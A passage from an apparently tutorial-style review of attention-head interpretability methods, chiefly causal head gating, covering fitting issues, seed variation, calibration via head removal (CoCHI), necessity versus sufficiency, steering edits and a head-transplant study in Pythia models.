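Both gates are high in G⁺ in either case, but the classes swap even though the model, texts and loss are the same. The shared first fit can't prevent this, because it gives the two later fits the same starting point only within one run. Another run can start with a different head's gate higher, so Nam and colleagues fit each model and task from ten random starts.

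The first fit is more useful for heads that are needed together. Suppose the loss contains 2 × (1 − A × B), where A and B are the gates of two heads, so each head helps only if the other is open. If both gates start at 0.2 and the downward push starts immediately, the upward pull on each is 2 × 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.064. This is weaker than the push of 0.1, so both close. A first fit without the push opens both gates. Once they are above about 0.26, adding the push can no longer close them, and they settle at about 0.94.

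Fitting is fast enough to repeat. Nam and colleagues report that it takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, and the package's example fits ten sets of gates with 500 updates without the penalty and then 500 with it. Fitting from more starting points doesn't make up for using too few texts. Ren and colleagues typically fit their gates on fewer than 50 questions, far fewer than the number of heads in Llama 3.1 8B. With so little data, a gate may reflect quirks of those questions.

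### What a maximum of 1 hides

A gate can't exceed 1, so the fit can't show whether strengthening a head would help. In this example, where a lower loss is better, head P works best at a gain of 2 and head Q at a gain of 1.

| Gain | Loss with head P | Loss with head Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Removing either head, P or Q, raises the loss by 1 nat. Without a penalty, both gates move towards 1. With a downward push of 0.1, P settles at 0.85 and Q at 0.74, so both are facilitating. P's higher gate doesn't show that it would work better at a gain of 2, because a head with a linear effect and s = 0.78 would also settle at 0.85.

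The lower limit also hides differences between heads. A head whose removal does the least harm and a head whose output would help if reversed both end up with gains near 0.

The experimenter can check whether a head would benefit from a gain above 1 by setting its open gate to exactly 1 and calculating the slope of the prediction loss there. For head P, the slope is −0.67, so a slightly larger gain would lower the loss. For head Q, the slope is 0. Testing a few gains above 1 then shows how far the loss keeps falling.

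Other methods allow larger gains from the start. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) splits each head's output into a part from the image and a part from the text, and allows any non-negative gain on each part. But it measures their effects by changing one head at a time rather than fitting all the gains together.

Raising the maximum in causal head gating would make the classes harder to interpret. With a range of 0 to 2, the upward push would move a neutral head to 2 instead of towards its normal strength of 1. Doubling many neutral heads could disturb later layers and make the heads look harmful. With a maximum of 1, the upward fit keeps heads close to how they work in the unmodified model.

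### Intermediate gates and rounding

An intermediate gate can mean that a head works best at partial strength, but it can also have other causes. In the first fit, a neutral head may have stayed near its starting value. In the later fits, the gate may have settled where the prediction loss balances the penalty. Head Q, for example, settles at 0.74 even though the model predicts best with its gain at 1. Repeating the fit with a smaller λ would move Q's gate closer to 1, while a head that works best at 0.74 would stay there.

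An intermediate gate can also be a compromise between texts. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and a head raises the logit difference by 4 on half the texts and lowers it by 4 on the other half. With the head removed, the logit difference is −1 on the first half and 3 on the second.

| Gate | Logit difference, first half | Logit difference, second half | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
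| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.68 | 50% |

The best single gate for all the texts is 0.5, but the best gate is 1 (head fully on) for each text in the first half and 0 (fully off) for each text in the second. Fitting each half separately would show this. Rounding the single gate to 0 or 1 would more than double the loss and halve the accuracy.

Gates are even harder to interpret in models that normalise the attention update, such as Gemma 2, which the package supports. If the gates of a layer with two heads fall from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.1, the update stays almost the same, because normalisation removes the common factor. The downward push can therefore lower both gates together, and an important head may end up with a gate below 0.5.

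Ren and colleagues and the package both assign classes using a threshold of 0.5, which separates gates of 0.49 and 0.51 but groups 0.51 with 0.98. Rounding several gates at once can cause more damage than the size of each change suggests. If two heads do the same work and each has a gate of 0.45, together they contribute nearly as much as one open head, but rounding removes both.

Some methods avoid the problem by forcing the gates towards 0 or 1 during the fit. Voita and colleagues used random gates, whose noise made intermediate values unreliable. Li, Cotterell and Sachan instead started with a soft choice among the heads and gradually sharpened it. When they left out the sharpening, their method never settled on a fixed set of heads.

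Causal head gating has neither mechanism, so rounding its gates produces a different model from the one the optimiser fitted. To claim that a set of heads is enough for a task, an experimenter needs to run the model with the rounded gates and report its loss on new texts alongside the loss with the unrounded gates.

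## Reading fitted gates

Nam and colleagues tested causal head gating on four models from the Llama 3 family: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and its instruct version, and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks covered mathematics (problems with worked solutions from OpenMathInstruct2), common sense (multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA) and syntax (a group of tests from BIG-Bench). They fitted gates for each model and task with ten random seeds, and each fit gave every head scores for facilitation, interference and irrelevance.

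### Removing heads in order of score

To check the classes, Nam and colleagues ranked the heads by each score and removed up to 50 of them, starting with the highest-ranked. They started with the model's gates at G⁺, the result of the upward fit. At each step, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with the chosen gates at 1 and with them at 0.

The results matched the labels. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, and removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it. Removing interfering heads raised it until none were left.

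This test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the optimiser had already closed the interfering heads' gates to raise the same log-probability. The test confirms that the fit worked and that the scores hold for gates of exactly 0 and 1. But the interfering heads are already off during the test, and a head can behave differently under those conditions than in the unmodified model.

Suppose either of two heads, A or B, can mislead the model on its own and add 1 nat to the loss. The upward fit keeps both closed, because opening either one adds the full 1 nat.

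| | Loss with A on | Loss with A off | Benefit of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around G⁺, with B off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unmodified model, with B on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test around G⁺ correctly labels A as interfering, but removing A from the unmodified model would not improve it. Nam and colleagues chose G⁺ over G⁻ because it keeps more heads, which brings the test closer to the original model. Repeating the test with all other gates set to 1 would show how much the remaining difference matters.

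### Shares of each class by task

A head belongs to a class here if its score for that class is at least 0.5. The last column covers the remaining heads, including interfering heads and heads whose scores are all below 0.5.

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 11.4% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 8.4% |

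Nam and colleagues conclude that small sets of heads are enough for syntax and common sense, while mathematics needs more of the model because it is more complex. Answer length may also contribute to this difference. Their loss uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, and a worked solution is much longer than the answer to a multiple-choice question. If a head lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per token, it lowers the total by 0.01 nats for a one-token answer and by 2 nats for a 200-token solution. With a λ of 0.1, a head has to lower the total by about 0.4 nats for its gate to stay open against the downward push, so the same head would count as irrelevant in one task and facilitating in the other. Fitting the gates with the loss averaged over tokens would separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

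### Variation between seeds

A head's class often changed when the gates were fitted with a different seed. Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads were classed as facilitating or interfering for at least one of the ten seeds, but few were for all ten. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of heads in the class for all ten seeds, then the percentage for at least one.

| Task and class | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
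|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, facilitating | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Syntax, interfering | 0.2 / 57.2 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.0 / 56.1 | 0.0 / 59.2 |
| Common sense, facilitating | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Common sense, interfering | 0.0 / 41.0 | 0.0 / 52.4 | 0.0 / 55.7 | 0.6 / 22.2 |
| Mathematics, facilitating | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |
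| Mathematics, interfering | 0.4 / 26.0 | 1.3 / 13.8 | 0.1 / 47.2 | 1.0 / 21.2 |

On syntax, only about 14 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B were facilitating in all ten runs. The classes are still more stable than chance. If each head had a 25.6 per cent chance of being facilitating in each run, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of heads would be facilitating at least once in ten runs and practically none would be facilitating in all ten.

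Redundancy explains why a head might be facilitating in one run and irrelevant in another, since the model may need only one of two heads. But some heads helped in one run and harmed in another, which redundancy doesn't explain. On syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5 per cent of heads were facilitating at least once and 59.2 per cent were interfering at least once. These figures total 127.7 per cent, so at least 27.7 per cent of the heads were in both groups. Nam and colleagues attribute such reversals to interactions between heads. For example, a head's signal might help when a later head is open to use it and do harm when that head is closed. Some reversals may also be noise from the fitting.

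Other methods that fit switches to a model show similar variation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, fitted switches to the connections between components in GPT-2, using sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. Across 20 runs from random starts, the method kept an average of 987 connections, and the reduced models preferred the correct name 99.95 per cent of the time on average. Only 20 connections appeared in every run, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. Twenty random selections of about 987 connections each would have covered about 15,000 connections, with none common to all 20. The runs therefore overlapped more than random selections would, but no run found the only set of connections that could do the task.

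The choice of loss accounts for part of the variation. When Chen and colleagues used another fitting method and scored only the task's answer, the lowest overlap between any two runs was 0.064. It rose to 0.340 when they required the reduced model to match the full model's probabilities for all tokens. Causal head gating scores only the target answer, so a similar change might make its gates more consistent. But it would also change what the gates measure. Closing an interfering head changes the model's predictions, so a loss that rewards matching the original ones would tend to keep that head open.

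### The 99 per cent correlation between models

Nam and colleagues also report that head scores were almost identical across models. They calculated 54 correlations, one for each combination of model pair, task and type of score, with an average of 99.2 per cent and a minimum of 94.92 per cent. This result and the variation between seeds come from comparing different things, so they need not conflict.

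Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so there is no natural way to match them head by head. Nam and colleagues don't explain how they paired the scores, but they present the correlations as a measure of how similar the *distributions* are. The simplest way to compare distributions is to sort each model's scores before pairing them. An invented example with four heads shows how much this can matter:

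| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Second model | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The scores have a correlation of −1 when paired by position. The correlation is 1 when each model's scores are sorted from highest to lowest, because the models have the same four scores. The 99 per cent figure therefore suggests that a similar share of heads helps with a task in each model. Most heads do not keep the same class when the experimenter repeats the fit, which is what the 84 per cent figure measures.

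### Agreement with causal mediation analysis

Nam and colleagues compared the gates with causal mediation analysis, in this case activation patching between pairs of matched prompts. They tested the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B on two groups of tasks. The first group had six word tasks, such as giving an antonym or a country's capital, each with ten solved examples in the prompt. They shuffled the examples' answers so that the prompt no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the unshuffled prompt. They counted a head as mediating if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the average. In the second group, the model had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA or ABB, and they used a test of statistical significance instead.

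The mediating heads had higher facilitation scores than the other heads in both groups, with p-values below 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁵. But each score was the head's highest over 10 fits for each word task or 20 for each pattern task. The highest was used because a mediating head may belong to only some of the sets of heads that are enough for the task, so its average score could be low.

Taking the highest score across fits makes any head much more likely to look facilitating. A head that is facilitating in a fifth of fits has an 89 per cent chance of being facilitating at least once in 10 fits, and a 99 per cent chance in 20. Nam and colleagues treated the other heads the same way, so this choice alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The difference supports the claim that heads identified by patching tend to be facilitating in at least one fit. But a high maximum doesn't show that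 patching would identify a head, since 72.8 per cent of this model's heads were facilitating at least once on syntax. Reporting the average score as well would show whether mediating heads are facilitating more often, which is a stronger kind of agreement.

### Losing one form of a task and keeping another

A facilitating head may help with any part of a task. To give an antonym after ten examples, a model has to work out from the examples that the task is antonyms, and it also has to know the antonym. Nam and colleagues' contrastive version of the method tries to separate these parts. It fits one set of gates to two forms of the same task:

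contrastive loss = loss on the form to keep − loss on the form to lose

Minimising this objective makes the kept form's answers more likely and the lost form's answers less likely. It should close the heads needed only for the lost form and leave open those needed for both.

As printed, the formula subtracts two losses that include the same penalty on the gates, with the same λ, so the penalties cancel and λ has no effect. Nam and colleagues specify a negative λ, so their code may apply the penalty only once. The subtraction also rewards damage well beyond the point where the model has lost the task. Lowering the probability of an answer to that task from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent improves the loss by 4.6 nats, while halving the probability of an answer the model should keep worsens it by only 0.7 nats.

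The method was tested on the six word tasks with the same 3B instruct model. Each task had one form with ten examples and another with a written instruction and a single example, so the second form wasn't purely a test of following instructions. The gates were fitted on five tasks and tested on the sixth, in both directions.

The model almost completely lost the unwanted form of the held-out task, which was not used in the fit. When the gates were fitted to lose the ten-example form, accuracy on that form of the held-out task fell to zero. This is good evidence that the closed heads do something common to ten-example prompts, whatever the task. They may infer the task, or they may do something simpler, such as handle a long list of questions and answers.

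The form that was supposed to survive did worse. The table gives accuracy on pluralizing singular words when that task was held out.

| | Ten examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98% | 98% |
| Keep examples, lose instruction | 92% | 0% |
| Keep instruction, lose examples | 0% | 21% |

Nam and colleagues describe the fall from 98 to 21 per cent as more modest than the fall to zero, but the model still lost most of its ability to do the task in the form they meant to keep. By their count, the instruction form held up in three of the six tasks and the ten-example form in four. Only English–French translation and changing present tense to past are in both groups, and antonyms are in neither. They conclude that the two abilities *may* be separable at the level of heads, depending on the task, which seems about right.

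A clean separation would be surprising in general. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that in GPT-2 Medium, the name task and a task about coloured objects have nothing in common in their wording but share about 78 per cent of their most important heads.

### Using gates to find heads behind confident errors

Ren and colleagues use fitted gates to change a model instead of describing it. Their method, CoCHI (Class-oriented Causal Head Intervention), aims to reduce confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It works in four steps:

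1. Sort the model's answers into four groups, by whether they are right or wrong and whether the model gave them a probability of at least 0.5.
2. Fit gates separately for each group, using the model's own answers as the targets.
3. Collect the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers, and add the heads that do not facilitate confident right ones.
4. Rank these heads by their gates and set the top few to zero for all questions.

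The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on five datasets of general, scientific and medical questions, and fitted the gates on up to 10 questions per group, or 40 per dataset. Its main text suggests removing 6 to 8 heads, but the appendix gives 10 for Llama and 8 for the other two models.

The main measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, the gap is 10 points. The table compares CoCHI with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted number. It gives the figures in percentage points and includes the spread between runs.

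| Dataset | Llama, temperature scaling | Llama, CoCHI | Gemma, temperature scaling | Gemma, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general) | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 6.0 ± 0.1 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 5.6 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 2.6 | 3.8 ± 2.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 6.2 ± 1.1 | 5.2 ± 1.9 | 6.9 ± 1.2 | 4.3 ± 1.2 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 12.0 ± 2.0 | 9.6 ± 1.7 | 17.8 ± 1.9 | 17.2 ± 0.7 |
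| SciQ (science) | 3.5 ± 1.1 | 3.3 ± 0.1 | 5.8 ± 1.8 | 5.6 ± 2.0 |

CoCHI has the lower error in all ten comparisons, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in most of them. But in seven of the ten, the improvement is smaller than the larger of the two spreads.

The improvement also depends on tuning. Ren and colleagues tried removing between 1 and 20 heads and, among the options that lowered accuracy by at most 1 per cent, kept the number with the lowest calibration error. The comparison is fair only if they chose this number using questions that were not part of the comparison. They also tried other confidence thresholds for sorting Llama's MMLU answers. The error was 4.9 points at 0.5, but between 6.4 and 7.1 at 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which is worse than temperature scaling. Of the other thresholds, only 0.2 was slightly better than temperature scaling, with an error of 5.6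 points.

### Whether the removed heads cause overconfidence

Better calibration after removing ten heads would not show that those heads cause confident errors. Ren and colleagues found that CoCHI improved calibration more on right answers with low confidence than on the confident wrong answers it was designed to address.

Their comparison of different sets of heads, for Llama on MMLU, also raises doubts. Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy.

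| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All that facilitate confident wrong answers | 20.4% | 47.5 |
| All that do not facilitate confident right answers | 23.9% | 15.2 |
| Only the "interfering" heads for confident right answers | 42.7% | 6.9 |
| Both groups together, without a limit | 21.9% | 38.5 |
| Random heads, "size-matched" | 21.1% | 43.3 |
| CoCHI's top few | 61.2% | 4.9 |

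Removing all the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers left the model unable to answer. The model probably needs many of these heads for any answer, right or wrong, such as those that read the options or produce a letter. A more specific set would be the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers and do not facilitate confident right ones. CoCHI takes every head that meets either condition, and none of the sets in the comparison consists of the heads that meet both. Another way to look for such heads would be to use the contrastive loss, with confident errors as the form to lose.

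Ren and colleagues don't specify which set the random heads matched in size. It was probably not CoCHI's set of ten, because removing ten random heads out of 1,024 should not reduce Llama to guessing. The same model kept about two-thirds of its score on school mathematics without 50 random heads. If the random set matched one of the large sets, the most important comparison is missing, which is with many random sets of ten heads, each given the same tuning. A few random sets would not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* originally reported a score of 36 per cent for one random set of heads in Pythia 1B, but eight further sets averaged 8 per cent.

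### The sign of the penalty in CoCHI

Ren and colleagues write that a positive λ closes gates, but under their printed loss, which subtracts λ times the average z, it would open them. This discrepancy doesn't affect which heads CoCHI removes, because swapping the two fits changes neither of the rules it uses. A head counts as facilitating if its gate is at least 0.5 in both fits, and heads are ranked by the larger of their two gates.

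The mismatch between the text and the printed loss does affect the "interfering" heads in the comparison above. Ren and colleagues define these as heads with a low gate in the fit with positive λ and a high gate in the other fit. If the text is right, their gates move the way λ pushes them, and Nam and colleagues call such heads irrelevant. If the printed loss is right, their gates close when pushed open and open when pushed closed, and there should be almost no such heads. Removing them cut accuracy to 42.7 per cent, so there must have been many. The code therefore probably follows the text, as the package on PyPI does, and the mistake is probably in the printed formula. If so, the drop in accuracy shows the damage from removing many "irrelevant" heads at once, not the effect of removing harmful ones.

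The ranking has a problem of its own, whichever sign is correct. Here it is applied to three example heads, one helpful, one neutral and one harmful:

| Head | Gate when pushed closed | Gate when pushed open | Larger gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Neutral | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Among the heads that do not facilitate confident right answers, the ranking puts neutral heads at the top and harmful ones at the bottom. CoCHI will therefore tend to remove the neutral heads first. Many heads will also have nearly the same top score, so small differences between fits could decide which ten it removes.

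Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions, where confidence is easy to define, and that heads may not be the only source of overconfidence. CoCHI may still be useful as a correction, since it takes about a minute to fit and adds no computation when the model runs, but the evidence that it has found the causes of confident errors is weak.

### How many fits to run and what to report

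Ten fits, the default in the package, are usually enough to show that a head's class varies. A head that is facilitating in 30 per cent of fits has a 97 per cent chance of being facilitating in at least one of ten. But ten fits are too few to measure how often a head is facilitating. If it is facilitating in 5 of 10 fits, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is 19 to 81 per cent. With 20 of 40, the interval is 34 to 66 per cent. Even a head that is facilitating in all ten fits may have a true rate as low as 69 per cent.

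The fit should be repeated on different texts as well as from different starting gates. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for important connections in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated each search on 100 datasets, each sampled at random with replacement from the original, and the selected connections changed considerably. In GPT-2 small, the effect of a single connection varied widely between inputs even when they measured it exactly, so better optimisation alone would not remove the variation. Fitting gates from several starts on each of several resampled datasets would show how much of the variation in the fitted gates comes from the start and how much from the texts.

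Mixing different kinds of prompt can add further variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the same model uses different circuits for different sentence templates, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. A varied dataset like OpenMathInstruct2 may need to be split by type of problem before the gates fitted on it are informative.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the Jaccard index for pairs of runs, which is the number of components that both runs selected divided by the number that at least one selected. Averaging it over all pairs is better than counting the heads that appear in every run, because that count can only shrink with more runs. The index also needs to be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random selections of 25.6 per cent of the heads, the share that facilitates syntax, would have an index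 of about 0.15. At 52.6 per cent, the share that facilitates mathematics, it would be about 0.36, so some of the greater consistency on mathematics comes from selecting more heads.

Experimenters should report the share of runs in which each head falls into each class. If they need a single list, they can set a cut-off in advance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models that process protein sequences, keeps components that appear in at least four of five runs. In one model, 180 heads appeared in at least one run, and 149 of them met this cut-off. These results are far more consistent than those from the gates on syntax, but the study uses a different method and a looser rule than requiring a head to appear in all ten runs.

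Combining many runs can also make a result repeatable. For each search in an image model, *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines runs on 1,000 randomly reduced versions of the data, and the results of 40 such searches had an average overlap of 0.973. But a stable average can hide differences between runs. If two heads do the same work and each stays open in half the runs, both will have an average gate of about 0.5, as if each were half useful. The individual runs would show that one of the two is always open and that they are almost never open together, so experimenters should publish the gates from every run along with the averages.

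## Deciding what a behaviour change shows

After scoring a head by removal, a sweep or a fitted gate, the experimenter still has to decide what to claim about it. This section lists the possible claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can scaling supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the head changes the behaviour | A correct hook and a measure with room to move | Yes |
| Removing it does more than removing matched heads | Many comparison heads, measured on new texts | Yes |
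| The effect is specific to the task | The same comparison on other tasks that the model performs well | Yes, for the tasks tested |
| The head does a stated computation | Changes to what the head reads or writes, with results that match the description | Not alone |

Huang uses a similar ranking of evidence, with correlation and decodability below any intervention. Information is decodable if a simple classifier can read it from the model's internal vectors, whether or not the model uses it. The evidence for the five copying heads in GPT-2 small reaches the second row of the table, because they had a larger effect than matched heads, but the effect's specificity to copying did not hold up. The evidence for DistilGPT2 also stops at the second row. Its chosen heads affected copying much more than arithmetic, but the model got no sums right, so arithmetic is not a task it performs well.

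### Necessity and sufficiency

A head is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the head's contribution is missing and the rest of the model runs as usual. Setting the head's gain to 0 tests this. A head is sufficient if supplying its contribution restores the behaviour in a run that otherwise lacks it. An experimenter can test sufficiency by keeping some heads at 1 and setting all the others to 0, but this also removes much of what the model needs for any task. Copying the heads' outputs into a run on another prompt is less disruptive.

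Heimersheim and Nanda point out that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Two redundant heads are each sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary, while two heads that the model needs together are each necessary but not sufficient.

Whether a head is necessary for a behaviour also depends on how the behaviour is measured. In *Copying Before Suppression*, replacing one head of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with its average output cut the logit difference between two names from 3.23 to 1.63. The model still preferred the correct name on 99.3 per cent of prompts, so the head is necessary for the full strength of the preference but not for the right answer.

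Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, tested both properties on the same heads. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 1,600 heads, read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The first letter of a code, such as the N in N18.9, indicates a broad area of medicine. Saha Roy replaced the outputs of a set of heads with their average values and measured what share of the model's preference for the letter it wrote disappeared. Saha Roy then copied the same heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary and measured what share of the preference came back.

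The table compares the highest-ranked heads for this decision with random heads and the lowest-ranked heads. A share above 1 means the model switched to another letter.

| Heads in the set | Removed: top | Removed: random | Removed: bottom | Restored: top | Restored: random | Restored: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
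| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

Eight heads, half a per cent of the total, account for most of the choice by either test. With 100 heads, removing either the top or the bottom set destroys the preference, so removal can't distinguish them at that size, but only the top set restores the preference. Saha Roy attributes the damage from removing large bottom sets to heads with large general effects.

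A late component can look sufficient because its saved output already reflects what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Putting the neuron's saved output into a run on random words makes the model output "Prize", although the head does nothing useful in that run. Saha Roy's heads may look sufficient for the same reason, because none of the top 40 is in the first 12 of the model's 40 layers.

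### Large effects and missing effects

Removing some heads changes the model's output even when it isn't making the decision being studied. Saha Roy repeated the removal test at points where the model was writing ordinary prose, with a random letter as the supposed answer. Even after a correction for multiple tests, 309 heads appeared to support the random letter and 282 to oppose it, together 37 per cent of all heads. Saha Roy therefore subtracted these effects before ranking the heads.

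If scaling a head doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is just as ambiguous. Another head may do the same work, later layers may compensate (self-repair), the measure may not detect the change, or the prompts may not require what the head does. To argue that a head is idle, an experimenter should also show that its direct contribution to the logits is small and that removing it still changes nothing when the heads likely to replace it are also turned off. This evidence would support the claim only for the prompts tested.

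### How clear a test is removal?

Kadem and Zheng call zeroing a head "a clear test of necessity" and consider head ablation the strongest available method for establishing causation in neural networks. Huang concludes that a single-head result, positive or null, is "not self-certifying" and needs a verified hook, an unsaturated measure, and matched heads evaluated on data not used in the selection.

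Kadem and Zheng accept that zeroing a head can push a model into states it never normally reaches, that backup heads can make the results misleading, and that ablation mostly tests whether a head is necessary rather than sufficient. Zeroing is still a clear test in a narrow sense. With the right hook and a suitable measure, it shows whether this model still performs this task on these prompts when the head's output is exactly zero, which is most of what someone needs to know to prune the head.

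Kadem and Zheng reason that if removing a head lowers performance, the head must have been contributing causally. Saha Roy's bottom 100 heads show that such a contribution may have little to do with the behaviour under study. These heads may supply something the model always needs, but they don't carry the choice of letter. Huang's position is therefore a better guide than Kadem and Zheng's to what a head contributes to a task. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend activation patching between prompts over zero or mean ablation, because it gives more control over which information changes and tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

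### Successful steering

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether making a model more truthful by changing a head's output is evidence that truthfulness is located in that head. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and followed an earlier method. It uses simple classifiers to find the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each of those outputs.

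In the first comparison, editing the chosen heads improved a combined score for truthful and informative answers much more than editing random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the same measurements had determined both which heads to edit and which vectors to add, so the random heads may have done worse only because their vectors were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. Random sets of 16 heads were then often as effective as the chosen set, and both came close to the result of training the output projections throughout the model.

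They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them were as effective as training the whole model, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier test. The behaviour can't be located solely in each of these five heads. The chosen heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, so they may be somewhat special for ranking fixed answers.

These edits have much more freedom than a gain, because they can make a head write something it never writes by itself. A successful gain is therefore better evidence that the head's own output affects the behaviour. But it doesn't show that the head normally produces the behaviour, since a strengthened head can override the components that usually determine it. The effect may also be limited to one kind of prompt, as it was for the gains that worked on questions about capitals but failed on other facts.

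### Strength and content

A head output is a weighted average of value vectors, and a gain multiplies every term of that average by the same number:

g × (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) = ga₁v₁ + ga₂v₂ + …

Here a₁ is the attention weight on the first token and v₁ is that token's value vector. A gain scales a head's whole output without changing the proportions of its parts. If a head puts 1 per cent of its attention on a name and 99 per cent on other words, a gain of 16 makes both parts 16 times as large.

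*Copying Before Suppression*, by Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin, studies Pythia models, which come with saved copies from many stages of training, on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. Early in training, the models go through a phase in which they prefer the repeated name, "John". The 160-million-parameter model did worst at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it favoured the correct name on only 31.7 per cent of prompts. Its predictions on ordinary text kept improving throughout this phase.

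At the low point, some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. To check that these heads copy, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with vectors from a prompt that had the other name there. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name. Scaling the heads' outputs could not have provided this evidence, because scaling doesn't change what the heads read.

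At the low point, the model also lacked a working suppressor. In the finished model, one head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Between the low point and the end of training, that head's attention to the second "John" rose from 0.9 to 93.4 per cent, and its direct effect on the name's logit went from −0.034 to −6.22.

The immature head's output might have been correct but too weak. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by multiplying the output by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to −0.744, −0.720, −0.655 and −0.535, and accuracy at a gain of 16 was only 36.3 per cent. In the 410-million-parameter model, a gain of 16 raised the logit difference from −0.702 to −0.590, and accuracy was 32.7 per cent.

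Next, they gave the early model the mature head's query, key, value and output matrices, along with that head's own biases. Everything else stayed as it was at the low point. The last column gives the share of the improvement from the low point to the end of training that this change recovered.

| Model | Logit difference, low point | After transplant | End of training | Accuracy, low point | After transplant | Share recovered |
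|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 31.7% | 68.7% | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 29.3% | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 36.3% | 81.0% | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight random heads at once recovered only −4.7, 10.7 and 5.9 per cent, so mature parameters don't help in general. In the 410M model, adding the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name raised the recovered share from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent.

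Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the early head is not a smaller version of the mature one. The gains alone don't quite prove this, because the logit difference was still rising at a gain of 16. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach zero at a gain of roughly 50, although an output that large would probably disrupt the model in other ways. The attention figures are stronger evidence, because scaling a head's output can't move its attention from other words to "John". The transplant changes where the head attends, what it writes and perhaps how strongly, so it doesn't show which of the four matrices matters most.

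The study also gives a clear example of information that can be decoded but does not cause the behaviour. At the low point, one direction in the residual stream distinguished repeated names from new ones. Subtracting more of this direction lowered accuracy from 31.7 to 23.0 per cent, whereas it should have raised accuracy if the direction had caused the wrong preference.

### Activation patching in both directions

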